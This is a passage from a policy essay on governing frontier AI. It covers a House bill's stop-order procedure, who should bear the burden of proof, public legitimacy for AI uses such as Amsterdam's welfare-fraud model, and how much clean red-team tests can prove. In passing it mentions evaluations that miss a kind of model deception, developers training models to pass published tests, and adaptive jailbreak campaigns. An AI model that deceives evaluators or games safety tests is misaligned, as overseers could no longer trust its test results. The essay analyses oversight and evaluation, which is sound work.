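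OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers an international forum led by the United States, which would certify companies and countries and could use access to advanced models as leverage. OpenAI has also published a plan for American regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this plan with Anthropic's on the power to block a deployment, which the evaluator in OpenAI's plan would not have.

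### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes in detail how a stop order might work. The House bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate changes before officials saw it. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days.

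The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This is a much broader question than how the model can fail. Skill at breaking into systems would not help a verifier estimate a model's value to hospitals or businesses. Under the bill, the department would approve each verifier's methods, and measuring benefits would probably be among the hardest parts of the assessment.

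If the verifier found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend changes. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was good enough. A company could pay up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to respond. But the bill's rules on verification set no penalty for rejecting the advice, so for most problems they amount to a legal duty to comply or explain.

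A company could lose the final say only if the danger were both catastrophic and imminent. Catastrophic means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through one of several listed routes such as a cyberattack. The process would then run as follows:

1. The verifier refers the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
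2. The secretary may issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary may issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding that the danger remains.
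5. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

An order could therefore keep a model off the market for 135 days before the secretary needed to renew it. Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a company might lose 45 days of business before a judge saw the evidence. The secretary would also appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, so the hearing is a weak check on a secretary who has already decided.

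These rules are still much clearer than the ones Anthropic faced in June. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might try to avoid the procedure by citing another national security reason.

The bill would not give the evaluator much more power in the earlier example, where Transluce finds two weeks before a launch that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of deception. A licensed verifier could report the gap directly to the government. But a gap in testing is not by itself an imminent catastrophe, so OpenAI could probably launch on schedule while it prepared its response.

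The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic AI risks, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate particular uses, so Utah would presumably keep its power over Nolla's prescriptions.

### Who should have to prove what

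Requiring the commerce secretary to justify a stop order means that a model stays on the market unless someone can show that it is dangerous. Some critics of AI evaluation argue that when experts cannot rule out human extinction, companies should instead have to prove that their work is safe before they continue. Leading researchers have warned that advanced AI could cause extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is and how to prevent it.

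Critics of outside testing argue that it can make matters worse. Evaluators look for particular dangers in particular models, often with limited time and with access that the company controls. If they find nothing conclusive, the company goes ahead, and the public is exposed to any danger that the tests were too weak to detect. The evaluators' involvement can also reassure people that someone independent is in charge. The critics would rather put the money and effort into campaigning for laws that restrict development.

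METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows how much the burden of proof can matter. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because it had other evidence. If it had lacked that evidence before the launch and had also seen no sign of serious danger, a rule requiring proof of danger would have allowed a release that a rule requiring proof of safety would have blocked.

Supporters of evaluation can reply that a legislature cannot sensibly ban models above a danger threshold if nobody knows how to measure the danger. Evaluators are developing those measurements, and some have also helped legislators understand the risks. This is a good reason to keep funding evaluation, but not for letting companies release models while the tests are still poor.

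The more serious difficulty is that it may be impossible to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too immature to certify safety. A law requiring such proof now would in effect ban new frontier models until the science improved. Some of the critics want such a ban, but people who expect AI to cure diseases or who think extinction very unlikely would regard it as a serious harm.

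A law could place the burden of proof on developers without requiring certainty. Drug companies have to show that the evidence from trials meets a standard set by the regulator, not that a medicine will never hurt anyone. Review boards ask whether risks are reasonable. AI regulators could demand stronger evidence as the possible harm increases, so that a developer whose model could help make a biological weapon would need far better evidence than one whose model writes advertisements. Regulators would still need tests good enough to tell those models apart.

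### What could go wrong with a veto

Weak tests would also be a problem for a regulator with the power to block a deployment. If release required that nobody could jailbreak a model, every model would probably fail. Anthropic suspects that no company can achieve perfect resistance. If release depended on a published test, developers could train their models to score well without making them safer. Hassabis proposes that the standards body write secret tests and update them, perhaps every quarter. That would reduce cheating, but officials would still have to decide what score is low enough to be safe, with little experience of models at that level.

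Delaying a model that finds software flaws by a month would keep defenders from using it in the meantime, as allied governments discovered when they lost access to Mythos. But deadlines put pressure on reviewers. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios that companies have such strong reasons to launch fast that any check before release "could easily turn out to be rushed". She suggests instead assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would also cover models that a company uses internally for months before selling them. It would work less well for models that anyone can download, because a regulator that found a problem after release could not recover the copies.

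The companies under review might also gain influence over the reviewer, which economists call regulatory capture. FINRA depends on money from the industry it supervises. Hassabis's standards body would too, and it would need developers' help to write its first tests. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all support some form of outside scrutiny, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported fears that such rules would entrench the largest companies. Those companies already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, while a small rival would have to pay for them before it could sell anything.

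Hassabis and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to limit this problem by exempting smaller developers. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, whoever made it. That protects university researchers and most start-ups, but a small company that built a frontier model would face the full review just as it became a serious competitor. The FRONTIER Act would exempt that company from review by the licensed verifier until it had also earned and spent billions of dollars, even though its model could be just as dangerous as a large company's.

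The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. Under such a rule, FedRAMP's assessors, who reportedly shared their doubts about Microsoft's GCC High only in private, would have been safer putting those doubts in writing. However, the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so people harmed by careless verification could seldom recover anything from the verifier.

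Politicians could use a government veto to punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Axios that referees must be separate from players and that the authority should therefore belong to government. Toner wants a technically capable agency alongside third-party audits and legal liability for companies, with neither side in full control. A fixed legal test, published reasons and court review would make favouritism easier to detect, but a company could still lose months of sales before it won its case.

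### Asking a court to decide

Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for a new regulator. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from company leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

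A court has some powers that an evaluator such as Transluce lacks. It can compel companies to hand over documents, which Transluce can only request, and it can question executives under oath. If it ordered a company to stop a deployment, the company would have to obey.

But the case is hard to win. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff and other resources to deal with the practice. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that developing advanced AI is an unfair way to do business, and that an order halting it is a suitable remedy. The executives' warnings are evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but do not establish how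 likely it is. As plaintiffs, the nonprofits also bear the burden of proof, which critics of AI evaluation want to place on developers.

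## The view that the public should decide which uses exist

Some researchers and campaigners think the public should be able to refuse a use of AI simply because people don't want it. By contrast, if the nonprofits win their case in San Francisco, it will be because the companies broke the law. The public's refusal could come from a legislature, a city council, a referendum or a body that represents the people affected.

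### Why legitimacy matters

A decision is legitimate when whoever makes it has the right to make it for the people it binds. It can still be wrong, as when a parliament passes a foolish law by proper procedure. Deciding well doesn't give someone that right, so a stranger who starts directing traffic has no authority even if he does it well.

Suppose a city wants to use an AI tool to score welfare applicants for fraud. Testers can measure how often the tool flags innocent people, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how many innocent people the city may investigate to recover a given sum. The company that sells the tool may run its business as it likes, but the applicants aren't its customers and never agreed to its terms. A safety regulator has legal authority, though usually only over whether a product is dangerous. The applicants could have good reasons to reject the tool even if it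 satisfied the testers, the company and the regulator.

The argument is much weaker for uses that people can avoid. An adult who dislikes chatbots can ignore them, and a majority that banned a harmless writing tool out of distaste would be interfering with other people's choices. A welfare applicant, however, has no other office to go to, and a pedestrian can't opt out of a police camera. The view is therefore most plausible for uses imposed on people, especially by the government.

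Under this view, a legislature can delegate the decision instead of requiring a vote on every system, as US law does for medical research when it lets institutional review boards refuse studies. Supporters object when testers, companies or safety regulators decide without that delegated authority.

### What public red teaming leaves out

AI developers sometimes invite the public to test their models. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to call one group of people less valuable than others. Judges accepted about half of the submissions as successful.

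Researchers from Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, watched the event. In October 2023, Friedler, Singh and colleagues concluded in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure. A leaked card number is an obvious failure, but people can disagree about whether an output is fair. The researchers also warned against treating red teaming as a seal of approval and recommended combining it with audits, impact assessments and public consultation.

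The DEF CON participants could choose how to attack a model but had no say in whether anyone should build it. In *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) wanted companies and policymakers to involve the public at every stage, including in asking "whether a technology is needed or desirable in the first place".

In 2025, Data & Society published a longer study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found that these events restricted people to evaluating systems that companies had already built. Developers might answer that a model is never really finished, because public feedback helps train the next one. The researchers thought that giving such feedback was a very narrow kind of participation, since it turns people's concerns into labelled data.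 One student who took part at DEF CON worried that the companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing to listen. A red-teamer whom a developer had consulted said it wasn't clear what the feedback had changed.

### Letting testers question the purpose

Testers could raise the question themselves. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start work before a project has a design, and to ask who is pushing for the system and why, how it could affect different groups, and how it might succeed technically but fail socially. These teams would include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will operate.

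Widening the red team's remit would at least raise the question of whether to deploy a system while cancelling the project is still cheap. But the organisation that wants the system would choose the red team and could keep its advice private. An ethicist on the team might predict that claimants will object, but has no authority to object or consent on their behalf. The wider remit would therefore give the organisation better advice, but it would not make the organisation's decision more legitimate.

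### Systems that fail at their purpose

Some uses are easier to reject because the system doesn't work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI ethics often overlook this possibility. A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. They describe how Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

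The researchers started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the causes into ten types. Only one consists of failures under deliberate attack, although a red team might also find some of the others, which include poor design, unexpected interactions with users and exaggerated claims by the seller.

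Two of the types are tasks that no system could perform. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on software that they said could predict criminality from a person's face. Even if nobody could fool such a system, it would be useless, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal. AI has become far more capable since 2022, so some systems that failed then would work now, but a better model can't extract information that the data doesn't contain.

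Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, made a related case against systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They found 47 examples and examined eight influential ones, including tools for setting bail, screening job applicants and investigating families for child abuse. They identified seven recurring flaws:

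- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. If a court sets a higher bail because it expects someone to reoffend, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely.
- Developers predict what they can measure. One health tool used the cost of patients' care to represent their medical needs, although people with poor access to care cost less.
- The data may not match the place of use. Some American courts used a risk tool although violent reoffending there was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, so they detained too many people.
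- Much of a person's future is unpredictable.
- Equal error rates between groups can leave deeper inequalities in place.
- A proper right of appeal takes staff time, which cancels much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Epic, a health software company, makes a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that illustrates the limits of prediction. Epic claimed that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the tool would rank the first as higher risk 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers later measured 63%.

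Wang and colleagues concluded that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can explain how a particular one avoids these flaws. In the later journal version (2024), they wrote that the approach fails "on its own terms", meaning it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They chose the eight cases for their impact, so the cases show that the flaws are common among prominent tools but can't prove that every such tool has them. Comparing a tool with its developer's promises also doesn't show whether it is worse than the people it would replace.

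This research gives reasons to refuse some uses, but it doesn't by itself show that the public should decide, since an expert agency could also reject tools that don't work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* recommends that campaigners focus on showing that some systems cannot work as claimed, and such evidence can persuade people who disagree about ethics. But the objection disappears if somebody builds a version that works. Anyone who would still oppose that version needs the argument from legitimacy.

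### Bans and approvals in practice

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI regardless of how well a system performs in tests. The article as adopted lists eight banned practices, and it has applied since February 2025. For example, it forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone, and building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

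The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators cited doubts about the science as well as the power that employers and schools have over people, so the ban rests partly on functionality and partly on legitimacy. The European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, while national governments wanted exceptions. Testing the cameras could not have produced the final law, which is a political compromise that allows their use for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people and preventing terrorist attacks.

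Some American cities require elected officials to approve surveillance technology in advance. In 2019 San Francisco banned its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, and required them to get the Board of Supervisors' approval for other surveillance tools. The public can also loosen these rules, as the city's voters did in March 2024 when they passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for at least a year before seeking approval.

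School districts have also restricted AI. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, New York City's education department blocked it on school devices and networks, citing worries about learning and about the safety and accuracy of its answers. The schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the policy that May, and school rules on AI have kept changing since. A chatbot that resists every attack could still write a child's essay, so evidence about learning would have been more useful to the city than tests of its resistance to attack, but ChatGPT was too new for much to exist. Officials had to choose between waiting for better evidence and letting children use the tools in the meantime, and parents could reasonably want a say in that choice.

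### How Amsterdam decided about Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials had good reasons to want Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, and an investigation could delay payments that people badly needed. The city hoped the model would lead to fewer investigations, find more errors, spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center. Officials also knew the risks, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

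The city based Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged case deserved investigation, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

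The city also had to decide what would count as fair treatment. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
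| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Most of these figures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The measures conflict because the groups differed in the data. Dividing 17.7 by 43.9 shows about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants didn't need investigating, so about 60% did. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants. When groups differ like this, making one measure more equal usually makes another less equal. The difference might reflect bias, since the labels came from past investigations.

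Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that no group would face a disproportionate number of needless investigations. But the reweighting that nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The choice of measure was defensible, but someone who cared most about parents, or about how often a flag was wrong, could reasonably have chosen differently.

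The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, heard about the project in late 2021. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, it called the project disproportionate and objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to using algorithms on citizens without democratic control. The city removed potentially discriminatory variables, including age, and continued the project. In effect, officials treated an objection to the project as advice on how to improve it. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

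The model screened nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. The city reported in its summary that the model produced fewer false positives than the old method and that the test for bias was inconclusive, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the main effect was more investigations. Lighthouse Reports also noted that the two methods could not be compared directly because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

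One likely cause of the extra investigations was a mismatch between the data and real life, which is one of the flaws Wang and colleagues list. More than half of the past cases in the data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the 0.56 threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the new bias was harder to explain or fix.

The project team wanted another 12 months. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had followed the project, advised the city to stop because the model could automate unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because he couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that the project had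 cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's advice.

Amsterdam's politicians made the final decision, but they based it mainly on the test results. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city might well have continued despite the Participation Council's objections. IJmker said the city still hadn't settled broader political questions, such as what kind of profiling it considered justified. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

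Stopping the model also meant returning to caseworkers, and the city had found in its own analysis that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

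Berkers's criticism is a good reason to ask the public to compare alternatives instead of voting on an algorithm alone. Amsterdam's residents could have compared the model with caseworkers, random checks and fewer investigations. De Zwart suggested another option, an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

### Slow and badly informed decisions

Public decisions can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its bans took effect almost four years later. Who suffers from the delay depends on whether a city requires approval in advance. If it does, a police department has to wait for a tool that might help it. If it doesn't, residents live with the tool while politicians debate it. San Francisco's voters shifted some of that burden from the police to residents when they passed Proposition E. Decisions can be faster when an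 existing body, such as a school district, already has the power to act.

Participants may also know too little to judge a system. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, someone who attended a public testing event in Tulsa said that many people there were beginners and that the event could overwhelm them. An expert on AI risk who had helped organise a public event thought people didn't care about the details of how AI is designed and "just want to be protected".

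That is a stronger argument against asking the public to test models than against asking them whether a use should exist. Welfare applicants don't need to understand machine learning to know what an unannounced home visit is like, and Amsterdam's Participation Council understood the model well enough to spot a discriminatory variable. But people need reliable information about error rates and alternatives, and the organisation that wants the system often supplies it. That organisation may also choose the participants and write the questions. The 21 challenges at DEF CON gave participants little opportunity to raise concerns the organisers hadn't anticipated. An independent body could choose participants by lottery and call its own experts, but the process would cost more and take longer.

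### Majorities and the people affected

A fair and well-informed vote can still harm a minority. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam, roughly 4% of the city's population, received welfare at the end of 2024. Everyone else could vote to investigate them more harshly without facing the same treatment. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal happened under an elected government. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn in their 2025 study against treating the public interest as a single thing, because doing so can overlook the rights of marginalised groups.

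Giving the affected group a veto would protect it, but other people have legitimate interests too, such as taxpayers' interest in preventing fraud. Few people would let drivers as a group veto breath tests. A more workable protection is to let elected bodies decide within limits that courts enforce. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how campaigners went to court against SyRI, a secret Dutch system that had combined government databases since 2014 to look for possible welfare fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, even though the legislature had authorised the system.

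### Models with no fixed use

Public approval is hardest to arrange for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that it is hard even to say definitively whether such models work, because representative tests are hard to design. One developer told Data & Society's researchers that the people who know how to reduce harm work "super far upstream", while those with the power to reduce it are much closer to the customer.

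Article 5 partly avoids the problem by banning purposes instead of models. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, whether it buys a specialised product or gives video of its staff to a general-purpose model. Legislators can forbid the uses they already oppose without foreseeing every other use, and can add more later. Enforcement is harder because authorities have to watch thousands of employers instead of a few developers, and an employer can start reading emotions with a general-purpose model it already has.

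A ban on particular uses also does little about dangers that begin with a model's release. Criminals who use a model to break into hospitals' computers are already breaking the law. To prevent such attacks, someone has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The public would need technical evidence to make that decision, and developers often keep that evidence confidential.

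## What test results can show about whether to deploy

Even if developers published every test result, people could still disagree about whether to release a model. Those who want evaluators only to report results think a test of how a system fails cannot settle that question, while those who want evaluators to advise against some deployments think it sometimes can. Which view is right depends on how much a test proves about failures and on what else matters in deciding whether to release the model.

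### What a clean test proves

Suppose a company builds an AI system to answer a million tax questions a day. Testers ask it 3,000 questions, picked at random from those that taxpayers really ask, and find no seriously wrong answers. The calculation used earlier for Utah's prescribing pilot applies here too. For n independent questions, the highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

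(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 3,000 questions, this 95% upper bound is 0.1%. At that rate, a system giving a million answers a day would get 1,000 of them seriously wrong. The true error rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from such a trial that the drug doesn't cause the side effect. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

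A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the odds for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of such requests would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, it would have a 59% chance. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

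Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors (2025)* describes a method that estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a test with 1,000 queries can help forecast the worst cases among 100,000. But the forecasts can be sensitive to which queries the testers choose.

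### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but an adaptive attacker's prompts are not independent, because the attacker uses what each refusal reveals about the model to write the next one. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial. If ten experts each send 300 prompts and none succeeds, the 3,000 prompts count as only ten clean trials. The upper bound on the success rate is then about 26%, so about one in four similar campaigns might still succeed.

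Even that bound applies only to attackers like those ten. Others may have more time, more skill or better tools. Once someone finds an attack that works, they can repeat it or publish it, and the failure rate in earlier tests is then a poor guide to how often the system will fail.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the attackers usually succeed against unsafe models and seldom succeed against acceptable ones. Kaur gives an example in which they would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Someone who thought a model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should lower their estimate that it is unsafe from 50% to 10% after one failed campaign. If the attackers would instead break 85% of acceptable models, the estimate should fall only to 40%. A developer can measure the attackers' success rate against unsafe models by giving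 them a model it knows is unsafe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

Automated tests can also contain fewer independent trials than prompts, because their designers often write many versions of one request. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within each group are slightly correlated, they may provide only as much information as about 880 independent prompts. That would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

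Test conditions may also differ from real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attacks might look more like the test prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A company may fail to switch on the safeguards it tested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on some traffic for eleven months. Testing the filters more thoroughly would not have helped, because that traffic never passed through them.

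### Weighing benefits against harm

Suppose the tax system's true error rate is 0.1%, the highest rate still plausible after the clean test. The average net value of a use is its benefit minus the failure rate times the harm from each failure. If each answer saves a taxpayer $2 worth of time and a wrong answer costs $1,000 in penalties, the net value is $2 − 0.001 × $1,000 = $1. If a wrong answer costs $5,000, the net value is −$3, and at a million answers a day the service does $3 million of net harm daily. The same test result therefore supports releasing the system in the first case and withholding it in the second.

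The system breaks even when p = b ÷ h. Once someone has supplied b and h, testers can work out how many clean trials would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below that level:

| Harm from a wrong answer | Net value per answer at a 0.1% error rate | Break-even error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +$1 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $5,000 | −$3 | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| $100,000 | −$98 | 0.002% | 150,000 |

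Testers can measure p, but b and h depend on who uses the answers, what they do with them and how easily they can recover from a mistake. A tax adviser on the test team might estimate b and h better than the company's engineers could, but that estimate would be based on knowledge of taxpayers rather than on the test.

The decision also depends on how much risk is acceptable while the error rate is uncertain. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%, Kaur calculates that 915 trials without harm would justify release. If the two possible rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, it would take 92,097. A regulator who thought the two mistakes equally bad would need hardly any evidence. The test doesn't establish how bad each mistake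 is or how likely each harm rate was to begin with.

Even with good values for b, p and h, the formula adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. But the taxpayer who pays a $5,000 penalty isn't compensated by strangers who each save $2, and may never have agreed to the risk. If the wrong answers went mainly to people who wrote in imperfect English, a positive total would not show whether the service had violated their right to equal treatment. The formula also leaves out alternatives. If the tax office's own staff gave seriously wrong answers 0.3% of the time, replacing them with the AI system could reduce harm even if the formula gave −$3 per answer. And a positive total would not give the company legitimate authority to decide for everyone affected.

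### What evaluations cover

Red teams often lack a clear definition of failure. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some looked for specific risks, such as those to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Testers with little time sometimes kept attacking one area because harmful answers were easy to produce there, and left harder areas unexplored. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour for only half of the exercises.

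Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions to ask before a test, including what level of risk would be acceptable. If nobody answers that question in advance, a company can look at the failures and then decide they are tolerable. The cases are several years old and companies don't disclose everything they do, so the cases can't show how common vague red teaming is now.

More precise tests can still be narrow. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of whether the model could automate AI research. METR used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. This work could inform a decision about that one danger, but it was not designed to show other problems, such as whether the model gave worse answers to some groups of people.

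In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on such questions in 186 reports that developers released with their models and in 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the subject, and 3 meant enough detail for readers to understand the result.

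Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders' studies 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort, because the researchers searched for outside studies that evaluated these subjects but scored developers' reports even if they contained no such evaluations. The scores also don't measure whether the evaluations were sound. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders seldom covered the subject either, because they depend on developers for the facts.

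Developers' reporting on environmental costs has fallen sharply since 2023. Their reporting on bias also fell but recovered in the last quarter studied. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Anyone using these reports to decide whether to deploy a system would learn most about the harms that developers had a commercial or legal reason to measure.

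### New York City's audits of hiring tools

A law can require an evaluation and still leave open whether the system should be deployed. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

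The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 24% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio measures one possible fault. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group, but it would be useless for finding good employees. The audit also doesn't have to examine bias against older or disabled applicants. New York's law gives applicants and regulators information they might not otherwise get, but an employer deciding whether to use the tool also needs other evidence.

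### A low risk and a possible warning

Even crossing a threshold may not settle whether to deploy a model. In its November 2026 review, METR rated the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July as low, yet thought they might have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold measures a change in the pace of research, not the chance of a catastrophe. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did during the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. A company could meet both conditions while its safeguards kept the risk of catastrophe low.

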